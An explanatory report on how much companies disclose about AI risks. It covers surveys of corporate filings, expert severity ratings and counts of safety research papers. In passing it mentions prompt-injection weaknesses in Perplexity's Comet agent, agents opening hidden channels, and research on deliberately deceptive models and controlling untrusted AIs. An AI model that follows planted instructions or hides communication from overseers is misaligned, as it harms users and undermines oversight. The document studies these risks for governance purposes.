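# Who is doing what about AI risks, and how much of it is public

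## What outsiders would need to know

Companies, governments and research groups all say they are working on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Some of that work is public, but it is spread across annual reports, research papers, web pages and legal filings with no common format, and no register lists who does what. The reporting gap is the difference between what an organisation knows or does about AI risks and what outsiders can learn about it.

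One thing outsiders would need to know is who is working on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks such as booking, buying or editing files with little human involvement. When agents from different companies deal with each other, the interaction itself can cause problems. As the Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* puts it, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Two pricing agents might drift into collusion, or one agent's error might spread to others that rely on it.

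Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call in June 2026 for research proposals worth up to $10 million. The company's partners are the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org. Outsiders can therefore identify some of the funders and the research they want: realistic test environments, a science of how networks of agents fail, sturdier protocols for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents already in use. The announcement doesn't include figures for the staff or computing power Google DeepMind itself devotes to the subject. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher there, said that there "just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet", in an MIT Technology Review article that The Living Library excerpted.

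*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, gives a guess, not based on a head count, that at most fifty people worldwide work full-time on multi-agent failures. The evidence from published work is firmer but older. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found no paper specifically on multi-agent safety among 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. (DeepMind had published on multi-agent interaction in general, which fell outside their definition.) In *Unmitigated?*, a survey of 200 large listed companies, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found that only one of the top 100 publicly recognises the risk of multi-agent failures.

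Neil Thompson directs MIT FutureTech, the research group behind several public databases on AI risk. His slides for the US standards agency NIST, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, still list what organisations do privately, and what AI labs and governments do to reduce the risks, as open gaps.

### Six things an organisation could report

Part of the trouble is that "working on a risk" bundles together several different facts, and an organisation can publish one of them while keeping the rest to itself. It could report:

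1. The risks it recognises. A risk acknowledgement is a public statement in which an organisation recognises that a given AI risk exists or matters, whether or not it describes a response.
2. The work it does on them, including research, tests and mitigations. A mitigation is an action that makes a risk less likely or less harmful.
3. The money, staff and computing power it spends on that work.
4. The commitments it makes, such as a promise not to release a model that fails a certain test.
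5. The results it gets, including the bad ones.
6. The incidents it has, meaning cases where its systems caused harm or nearly did.

Any of these can be poorly reported even when the others look well documented. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. It found a reference to a safety framework, which is a commitment, for half of the agents. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the index's 240 safety entries, 135 were empty.

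Comet is a web browser from the company Perplexity that acts on the user's behalf. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself. Outside security researchers identified several prompt-injection weaknesses in it during 2025.

Reports of work can also be too vague to be useful. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the MIT AI Risk Initiative at MIT FutureTech extracted 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents. Many were listed without the risk they were meant to reduce. Another 125 were labelled "risk management", which the Initiative warned was so broad that an organisation could do almost anything about AI risks and believe or claim that it was managing them. Similarly, a developer that reports extensive testing may never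 have tested two agents together. According to Google DeepMind, most safety evaluations look at models in isolation.

Funders have to state a sum in a grant call because they want applicants, but organizations have no such reason to publish their internal budgets. As Thompson cautioned, most cases of harm from AI go unreported, so a short public list of incidents is weak evidence of a good record.

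### Where the information might appear

Five kinds of document contain most of the information about work on AI risks that is public or could be made public. Three come mainly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | A company's management, usually to meet stock-market rules | Investors, analysts, regulators | Auditors check the accounts; passages on AI risk get much lighter scrutiny |
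| Research paper | Researchers inside or outside companies | Mostly other researchers | Peer reviewers, if the authors submit it to a journal or conference; many papers circulate without review |
| Model report (also "model card" or "system card") | The developer, on one model's abilities, tests and safeguards | Customers, researchers, journalists, officials | Often nobody outside the company, though some include tests by outside assessors |
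| Safety framework | The developer, on how it will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what it will then do | Much the same people, plus the developer's own staff | Mainly the developer itself |
| Confidential report to a regulator | The developer, where a law or agreement calls for it | Officials at the agency | The agency, if it has the staff and powers to follow up |

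An outside assessor is a body other than the developer that has access to test a model or inspect the developer's safety work.

Each type of document suits some of the six kinds of information better than others. Annual reports are well suited to describing the risks a company recognises, research papers to describing its work, safety frameworks to setting out its commitments, and model reports to presenting results. Companies increasingly report incidents confidentially. As Saeri and colleagues note, the European Union requires companies that build the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, and California requires frontier developers to report theirs to a state agency, which does not make the reports public. No type of document is devoted to the money, staff and computing power used for safety.

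A model report normally accompanies a release, so a model that a developer uses only in-house, for instance to help build the next one, may have no public document. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes what such a document should contain, taking into account new laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice.

### Why counting needs a fixed list of risks

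A risk taxonomy is a fixed list of kinds of AI risk that people can use to sort documents, laws or papers. Using one forces people to decide which descriptions refer to the same risk before they count anything. For example, someone reading a thousand documents to find out who is working on multi-agent risks might find that one mentions "coordination failures between agents", another "systemic effects of autonomous trading", and a third "unexpected interactions".

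Many lists of AI risks already existed, but Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) found in *The AI Risk Repository* that the lists conflicted and used the same words, such as "privacy", for different things. On average, a document covered eight of the 24 risks in the list the team drew up, and the broadest covered 19. Two researchers using different published lists could therefore read the same company reports and find different gaps.

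To solve this, they merged the lists. They copied each risk into a database with its original description, chose the existing classification that fitted best, sorted the risks into it, changed the categories where something didn't fit, and then repeated the process. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the database grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025. One way to sort the entries is by cause, based on whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Sorting by subject, into seven domains and 24 risks, is more useful for comparing organisations.

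| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; AI security vulnerabilities |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
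| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human creativity; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI misalignment; dangerous capabilities; capability and robustness; transparency and interpretability; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains the less obvious of these names. Loss of consensus reality means that personalised misinformation leaves people without shared facts. Competitive dynamics are races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems early. Misalignment is an AI system acting against human goals or values. Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or hacking, that could enable mass harm whoever uses them. Capability and robustness,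 despite its name, covers systems that are not capable or reliable enough. Multi-agent risks come from the incentives of interacting agents, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and from the structure of the systems they form, which can cause cascading failures and new security holes.

Sorting still takes judgement. Thompson showed a passage from a document in which a company warns that criminals can use AI to scale up scams and phishing, and that AI can itself introduce new weaknesses into computer systems. Those two sentences cover at least three entries in the table: fraud, cyberattacks and security vulnerabilities. Someone who recorded only "cyber risk" would miss two of them.

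Multi-agent risks are on the list but appear in only 5% of the documents that Slattery and colleagues had collected by 2025, compared with 63% for discrimination. The MIT AI Risk Initiative later had a language model rate about 1,000 laws, bills and other governance documents against the same list, and multi-agent risks were among the five least covered. Most of those documents are from the US federal government, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the world. The model also tended to rate documents as covering risks they did not cover, so the true coverage is, if anything, even lower.

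### Who needs to know

Organisations that have to divide up the work have the most immediate need for information. A company whose purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers' agents controls only its own side, and cannot judge how the agents work together without knowing what the others have tested. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies gaps for policymakers that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. A similar problem arises within a single product. Staufer and colleagues describe a tool from the software company HubSpot that businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. Each can reasonably assume that the other has dealt with a given risk.

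Regulators need the information because the rules they enforce rely on companies to find and manage their own risks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that governments cannot respond to new risks without current and reliable safety information, and that developers should report it to trusted actors in government and industry. Regulators do not always need that information to be public, but funders usually do.

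Funders who want to pay for research that would otherwise not happen need to know what AI companies are doing or about to do. Delaney and colleagues point out that without this knowledge, a funder may duplicate the companies' research or miss the chance to fund different approaches. In 2024, they named multi-agent safety as one of three areas likely to move slowly without outside money, because companies had little incentive to work on it. The 2026 funding call fits that forecast fairly well, since it pays for research outside the companies. OpenAI gave a similar reason in February 2026 for putting $7.5 million into The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Business Today reported the company's argument that independent teams can pursue ideas that do not fit any one organisation's roadmap.

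### Why organisations withhold it

Protecting trade secrets is the most familiar reason for withholding information. Safety research can make a model more capable as well as safer, so publishing it may help a competitor. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports that vendors selling AI to governments said they also worry that public-records laws may expose whatever they hand over. Smaller firms without large legal departments were the most worried.

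Security is a better reason for withholding some facts than others. An attacker who knows exactly how a safeguard works is closer to defeating it. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says developers can safely publish general details of a risk, particularly when other systems have already demonstrated it. It is also hard to see how an attacker would benefit from learning how many people a company has working on multi-agent risks.

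Legal liability skews what companies publish about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) contrasts good scores on capability tests, which help to sell a model, with published risks, which may turn up later in a customer's lawsuit. The 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied show a mild version of the expected pattern, with capability benchmarks published for nine and internal safety results disclosed for five.

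Reports also take staff time, and Delaney and colleagues mention that some research probably stays unpublished because nobody wanted to write a paper. This obstacle is the easiest of the four to reduce. The California report recommends that governments ask for information companies already hold, avoid duplicate requests and build a decent interface for submitting it. It also lists objections on grounds of personal privacy, compelled speech and delay to innovation.

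An outsider cannot tell which of these reasons applies, or whether there is anything to withhold. Saeri and colleagues observe that a company that manages a risk well but says nothing about it looks the same as one that does not manage it at all. Staufer and colleagues therefore used two codes in their index, "None" where they had confirmed that something did not exist and "None found" where they had failed to find it. They also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries; 23% responded in some form, and they received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

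## What the world's largest companies say about AI risks

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 200 large companies and recorded which of the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy each company acknowledges in its public documents. They did not try to judge how well each company manages AI risks.

### How the team counted

The sample is the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025, from Nvidia down to the broker Charles Schwab, plus 100 drawn at random from ranks 101 to 1000. Large companies have more reason than small ones to mention a risk they know about, because they publish a great deal and investors and journalists read it.

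In January and February 2026 the team searched each company's website, collected its latest annual report, and used AI agents to look for anything the website searches had missed. A language model screened the 13,999 search results, and a human reviewer made the final decisions. On a test set of 86 results, the model's decisions matched a human's 80% of the time, which is too low to rely on the model alone. That left 539 documents. Of these, 223 were annual reports, and the rest included sustainability reports, statements of AI principles and company policies. The team left out marketing material. It also left out model reports, because they describe individual systems rather than how the company is run.

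The team then used 165 search terms to find 7,085 passages, and OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 classified each one by whether it acknowledged an AI risk and, if so, which. A general remark about "privacy concerns" with no link to AI did not count. In one passage, the chipmaker Intel warns that language models can perpetuate biases in their training data, and that people can manipulate the models to spread misinformation or write phishing emails. The team recorded this passage as acknowledging discrimination and fraud, though another reader might have added disinformation.

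To find out how much such judgements vary, people independently coded 500 of the passages. The team measured agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two people. The model agreed with the human coders at least as well as they agreed with each other, but the human figures also show that people quite often disagree about what counts as an acknowledgement. A person then reviewed the evidence for each company and each risk before settling the result.

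In June 2026 the team emailed the 178 companies it had found addresses for, sending each a link to a page listing its documents and inviting corrections. Of the 173 emails that arrived, 16 got a response. This is a weak check, since a company that didn't reply may have had nothing to correct or may never have read the email.

### What companies acknowledge

Of the top 100 companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks. The other 68 made 292 acknowledgements, out of a possible 2,400 (100 companies times 24 risks). Just over half of the 292 concern five risks: discrimination (41 companies), weapons and cyberattacks (35), fraud and scams (29), loss of privacy (26) and devaluation of human creativity (25).

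The last of these names is a little misleading, because most of the examples that Saeri and colleagues quote are about intellectual property rather than concern for artists and writers. Disney is unsure whether copyright will protect works made with generative AI, Apple warns that AI tools may reproduce copyrighted material, and the chip designer Qualcomm worries about losing rights in its own products. An exception is the Japanese trading company Itochu, which describes how imitation voices harm voice actors.

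The estimate for the top 1000 companies depends on weighting. The team drew 100 companies from the 900 in ranks 101 to 1000, so each of them stands for nine. The published estimate is that 38% of the top 1000 acknowledge at least one risk, which implies that 35 of the 100 randomly drawn companies did so:

(68 × 1 + 35 × 9) ÷ 1000 = 383 ÷ 1000, or about 38%

The remaining 62% acknowledge none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). The team counted every company in the top 100, so all of the sampling uncertainty comes from the companies it drew at random. If one more or one fewer of those randomly drawn companies acknowledged a risk, the estimate would change by 0.9 percentage points.

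This makes the estimates for rare risks fragile. Only one company in the sample, the Dutch information firm Wolters Kluwer, acknowledged competitive dynamics. Its e-book mentions that some vendors may be tempted to cut corners to stay competitive. Because the company is counted nine times, this one remark about other companies leads to an estimate that 0.9% of the top 1000 acknowledge the risk.

Technology companies acknowledge the most AI risks. Among the top 100 companies, those in the information sector, which includes software, telecoms and media, acknowledged 7.1 risks on average. Banks and insurers averaged 2.9, and a group of miners, builders, food companies and other manufacturers averaged 0.6. The 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI models averaged 8.1.

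Even these 13 companies acknowledged some risks much more often than others. Eleven acknowledged discrimination, but only two, Alphabet and IBM, acknowledged misalignment. Alphabet's entry quotes the 2024 version of Google's safety framework, which notes that protection against systems acting adversarially against humans may require additional components.

The 15% shows that these companies' corporate documents rarely mention misalignment, but it is a poor guide to how many frontier developers take misalignment seriously. The sample covers only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The 13 include Nvidia, Apple and China Mobile because the team counted any company that creates a general-purpose model. The team also left out model reports, so a developer could discuss misalignment at length in every model report it publishes and still not count towards the 15%.

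### Which risks experts consider most serious

A low count is worrying only if the risk matters. Many AI risks have no track record from which to calculate odds, so *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

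The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments take no new measures.

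These probabilities may be too high. As the paper acknowledges, experts in a field often consider extreme outcomes much more likely than people with a good forecasting record do, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. But the comparison with companies uses only the order of the risks, which would stay the same if the experts exaggerated them all equally.

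A more serious problem is that different people rated different risks. Only people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities rated them, and they may be especially concerned about their own subject. The survey provides a partial check, because it also asked all the experts to pick their three biggest concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities were still among the top five, but overreliance on AI came 8th by this measure and 20th by severity. The severity ranking therefore seems more trustworthy at the top than further down.

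### Acknowledgement compared with severity

This table shows some of the results.

| Risk | Top 100 companies acknowledging it | General-purpose developers acknowledging it (of 13) | Experts' estimate of the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 85% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 62% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 46% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 69% | 44% |
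| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 69% | 37% |
| False information | 16% | 46% | 52% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 31% | 54% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 15% | 39% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 8% | 34% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Saeri and colleagues ranked 23 of the risks by severity and by how many of the top 100 companies acknowledged them, then compared the two orders. They left out AI welfare because the experts had found the questions about it hard to interpret. Their measure, Spearman's rho, is 1 if the orders are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. It was -0.16, with a confidence interval from -0.54 to 0.28. With so few risks to compare, the true relationship could be weakly positive or fairly strongly negative. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies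 mainly acknowledge the most serious risks.

It is not clear that companies should discuss power centralisation and competitive dynamics in their annual reports, because these risks mostly harm society at large. Saeri and colleagues point out that companies tend to report risks that affect their own finances. That would explain why "weapons and cyberattacks" is the one risk near the top of both lists, since hackers use AI to attack companies.

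The paper's discussion section also describes misalignment and multi-agent risks as severe, but both score below the median of 40% in the paper's table, and multi-agent risks have the third-lowest score of all 23. The argument that companies should say more about these risks is based on who is responsible for them.

### Acknowledgement compared with vulnerability and responsibility

The survey asked how vulnerable each of 14 industry sectors is to each risk, from 1 to 5. Vulnerability meant how much a sector depends on or deals with AI, and how badly it would suffer if the harm occurred. Vulnerability is a fairer test than severity because it compares each company with the risks of its own industry.

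In the top 100, each extra point in experts' ratings of a sector's vulnerability to a risk went with a 7.4 percentage point rise in the chance that a company in that sector acknowledged the risk. Yet even where the experts rated a sector extremely vulnerable, companies failed to acknowledge the risk 77% of the time. For example, the experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to both fraud and security weaknesses in AI systems. Of the 21 financial companies in the top 100, 11 acknowledged fraud and 2 acknowledged the security weaknesses.

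Some of the 7.4-point rise probably comes from the information sector. The experts rated it extremely vulnerable to 22 of the 23 risks, and its companies write more about AI than those in any other sector. This would produce a rise even if no company had matched its disclosures to the risks it faced.

To rate responsibility for a risk, the experts considered who ought to lead on it, who has the skills and resources to address it, and who contributes to the harm. They rated several roles a company can play, including developing general-purpose models, supplying chips, computing power or data, and deploying AI in products or internal operations. Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between these ratings and the risks companies acknowledge.

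For general-purpose developers the test is weak, because the experts rated their responsibility for every risk between 4.0 and 4.9 out of 5, which leaves little variation to compare with their disclosures. Still, far fewer developers acknowledge misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which share the highest rating, than acknowledge discrimination, which scores 4.6.

The experts' ratings of responsibility varied more for suppliers of chips, computing power and data, and these companies' results are less bleak. At least 40% of them acknowledged each of the five risks for which the experts held them most responsible, including environmental harm. But 48% also acknowledged discrimination, for which the experts held them barely responsible.

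The experts rated deployers' responsibility for multi-agent risks at 4.7, higher than for any other risk. IBM is the only company in the top 100 that acknowledges these risks. The paper's example, from an IBM document on AI agents, is a one-sentence warning that poor checks on inputs and outputs could let agents working in the background open hidden channels. Outsiders will therefore learn almost nothing about multi-agent risks from corporate reports.

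### What other counts found

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 30,000 annual company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. The share of companies mentioning AI in their risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to over 43% for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022. By 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it in their business description.

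That 43% is higher than the 38% for the world's top 1000 companies, even though the filings come from more than 7,000 companies, many of them much smaller. The two studies counted different things, and a filing counted if its risk section contained any AI keyword. A company that warned only that the EU's AI Act will raise its costs would count, even if it didn't acknowledge that its AI might harm anyone. When the researchers read the filings of 50 companies closely, they found an average of 11 sentences on legal risks and 8 on competition, but only 5 on risks to society.

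None of those 50 filings mentioned environmental harm from AI, job losses, dangerous capabilities or multi-agent risks, but Saeri and colleagues found that 16 of the top 100 companies acknowledged environmental harm. Their review also covered sustainability reports, which probably explains part of the difference.

*Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, a review by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell for the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, supports that explanation. It covers the latest formal reports available in July 2025 from 25 technology companies and 25 others. Environmental effects appeared in the sustainability reports of 24% of the companies and the financial reports of 12%. Legal risks appeared in the financial reports of 82% and in none of the separate AI reports. Someone who reads only one kind of report can easily conclude that a company ignores a topic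 it covers elsewhere.

The review's figures were also higher overall. For example, 64% of its companies covered bias or fairness, while 41% of the top 100 acknowledged discrimination. Half of its sample were technology companies, and the reviewers counted borderline cases as disclosures. They did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check the entries or follow a company over time.

UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation also have a dataset on how companies govern AI. It is based on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics rather than a list of risks, so its results cannot be converted directly into counts like these.

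Vagueness is a problem in all of this material. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the largest technology companies tended to blame risks to society on other people's misuse and rarely mentioned their own part in them. In its filing, Meta warns that it may lack insight into, or control over, what third parties do with AI technologies. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that companies often listed bias or privacy as a risk without giving its likelihood, its severity or any trend. Companies gave almost no numbers on how AI affects people, and those that published model reports did not include the findings in their corporate reports. Counting only whether a company mentions a risk therefore makes its reporting look better than it is, because a passing mention counts as much as a page of analysis.

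### Mitigations that do not name a risk

Saeri and colleagues also recorded whether companies reported any mitigation. Of the top 100 companies, 71 did, but only 68 acknowledged at least one risk, so at least three must have described a safeguard without naming any of the 24 risks. A company's silence about risks therefore doesn't prove that it is doing nothing about them. Companies may also acknowledge a risk without acting on it, since earlier research on environmental reporting found that they can publish a statement instead of changing what they do.

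The team planned to match each mitigation to the risk it reduces, but dropped the plan because companies rarely gave enough detail. Their draft list of mitigation types added to the problem, because even human coders often disagreed about which type a passage described.

One of Microsoft's reports explains a risk, what the company did about it and how well that worked. Testers found that a model inferred sensitive facts about users from their voices in 27% of test prompts. After Microsoft added an instruction telling the model not to do this, the rate fell to 0.4%. By comparison, the Chinese company Baidu reports "targeted content governance measures" against harmful AI-generated content, a phrase too vague to show what the company did.

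Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for both the company study and the expert survey. It reviewed the designs but, according to both papers, did not influence the data collection, analysis or reporting. The bank is not one of the 200 companies, but some of those companies help fund the MIT research group. The results are unfavorable to large companies, and anyone who suspects bias can redo the count using the public data and code.

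### A three-tier reporting scheme

Saeri and colleagues propose that companies report on a fixed set of risks that depends on their size, sector and role:

1. All large companies would report on a small common core, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks.
2. Each company would add the risks to which its sector is vulnerable, such as fraud for a bank.
3. Each company would also add the risks for which its role makes it responsible, such as multi-agent risks for a company that deploys AI.

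So a large bank that uses AI would report on at least cyberattacks, fraud and multi-agent risks. The model for this is climate reporting, which separates a company's own emissions from its suppliers' and customers', and has guidance for each sector.

The expert ratings are supposed to determine which risks go into the second and third tiers, but they filter out very little. The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 23 risks, and rated deployers "highly responsible" or above for all 23. If "highly responsible" were the threshold, every company that deploys AI would have to report on the whole list, which the tiers are meant to prevent. The scheme would need either a much stricter threshold or a ranking that selects a few risks for each company.

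It is also uncertain how much mandatory reporting would achieve. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them. But most AI risks have no equivalent number that a company can measure and reduce. Cybersecurity may be the closer comparison. US companies wrote more about their cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance, but according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures improved.

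Security concerns need not stop companies from disclosing how they manage AI risks. Under US cybersecurity rules, listed companies must already describe publicly how they manage cyber risks, while operators of critical infrastructure report the details of incidents and weaknesses to regulators in confidence.

The most useful part of the proposal may be its requirement that companies state which risk each mitigation addresses. This would make vague claims harder to write and let outsiders see which risks have no mitigation. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, sets a precedent by requiring an organisation to list every control and justify including or excluding it. In the second version of the G7's voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework, released in May 2026, companies are still not asked to link each mitigation to a risk.

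## Which safety research AI companies publish

Corporate documents rarely describe a mitigation in enough detail to show what the company did. Research papers usually do, because they explain what the researchers tried and how well it worked. Counting papers may therefore be an easy way to find out which risks a company is working on, but people who have tried it got quite different results, depending on what they counted as safety research and where they looked for it.

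### Research on building safer models

Delaney and colleagues counted research on "safe AI development", which they define as developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They excluded research on ways to correct systems already in use, technical tools for regulators, and defences in the wider world such as better cybersecurity.

The team read through the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and wrote a program to search for safety terms in the titles of papers on arXiv, where AI researchers post papers before peer review. They included a paper if one of the companies had published it on its website or employed its first author. They then used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to the single category that fitted best, and checked the results with a language model. The first version had only 61 papers because faulty code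 had excluded relevant ones. The corrected version has 80.

| Approach | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training models on people's judgements, including where the answers are hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Making models behave acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
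| Safety evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring and reducing any tendency to gather power or resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | Getting models to report accurately what they believe and how they reason | 3 |
| Safety by design | Finding fundamentally safer ways to build AI, for example with mathematical proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
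| Model organisms of misalignment | Building simple models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reducing risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Preventing harm from a model even if it is misaligned | 0 |

The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is partly a result of the search method. DeepMind helped develop Melting Pot, a set of scenarios for testing how agents cooperate, but the title "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of the search terms. Other relevant papers were not counted because their first authors were from outside the company. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, but the team did not describe its work in terms of safety.

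Since a count of papers can't include unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of research gives a company a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, or a more useful product. Research on human feedback offers all three benefits, while research on model organisms, such as deliberately deceptive models, offers almost none. News that a company had built a deceptive model on purpose could alarm the public and give governments evidence for new rules. If one of the company's products later caused harm, a court might also be more likely to find the company negligent because it had known about the danger.

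AI companies have a moderate incentive to research multi-agent safety. Customers will want agents that cooperate well, but when agents from several companies cause harm together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each company has less to lose.

Delaney and colleagues deliberately left what founders and staff care about out of their analysis. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and they suggest that its history and values might explain this better than incentives all AI companies share.

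### Harms after release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader definition, which included technical and policy research that identifies or reduces harm from AI, or makes models more reliable, before or after release. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025.

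The researchers found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, a free research database, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they added papers listed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, for a total of 9,439 on generative AI. They kept those with at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias" and "testing", then had an OpenAI model reject any that were not about safety or reliability. A model sorted the remaining 1,178 into eight categories. By this definition, safety and reliability made up 15% of the companies' papers (383 of 2,540) and 12% of the universities'.

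The companies concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. The companies had published very little on the safety of AI agents, alone or in groups, which was one of the eight categories.

To study harms after release, Strauss and colleagues searched all 9,439 papers for words linked to particular risks and uses. They split credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

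| Topic | Papers by companies | Papers by universities | Share of these papers about safety or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Audits, standards and model documentation | 7 | 15 | 85% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 38% |
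| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |

These topics made up only 4% of the companies' papers. None of the papers on persuasion and similar behaviour covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, although Character.AI was already facing lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a keyword search. The listed search terms for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search might miss a paper about doctors and patients. The figures could also be too high, since only about a quarter of the medical papers were about safety or reliability. But only a badly flawed search would miss a substantial body of company research on, say, persuasion.

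Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives, since a company that learns its chatbot is addictive has good reasons not to publish the finding. They also blame a common belief among AI safety researchers that the greatest danger comes from the model itself rather than from how people use it.

Neither explanation fits the universities very well. They sell no chatbots, yet these topics made up only 6% of their papers. Lack of data probably matters more for them, because the companies hold nearly all the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics limited samples of those records and accredited auditors more, with legal protection for everyone involved.

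### What share of research is about safety

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, tracks the output of three AI companies over time. Its author collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then used only the titles to classify each item as safety, capabilities or something else. The post does not define these labels.

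Safety's share of published research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell markedly at Anthropic. The fall is surprising because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three, but the author notes that it could mean Anthropic's product teams had started to publish more. The count also missed many safety posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment blog, including the results of an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

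Safety's share of a company's papers can also rise because the company publishes less of everything else. Suppose a company publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others in a year, so that safety's share is 20%. The next year it keeps 40 of the others secret to protect its lead. Safety's share rises to 33%, even though the company has done no more safety research. Google DeepMind's many papers in other sciences have the opposite effect, lowering safety's share of its output.

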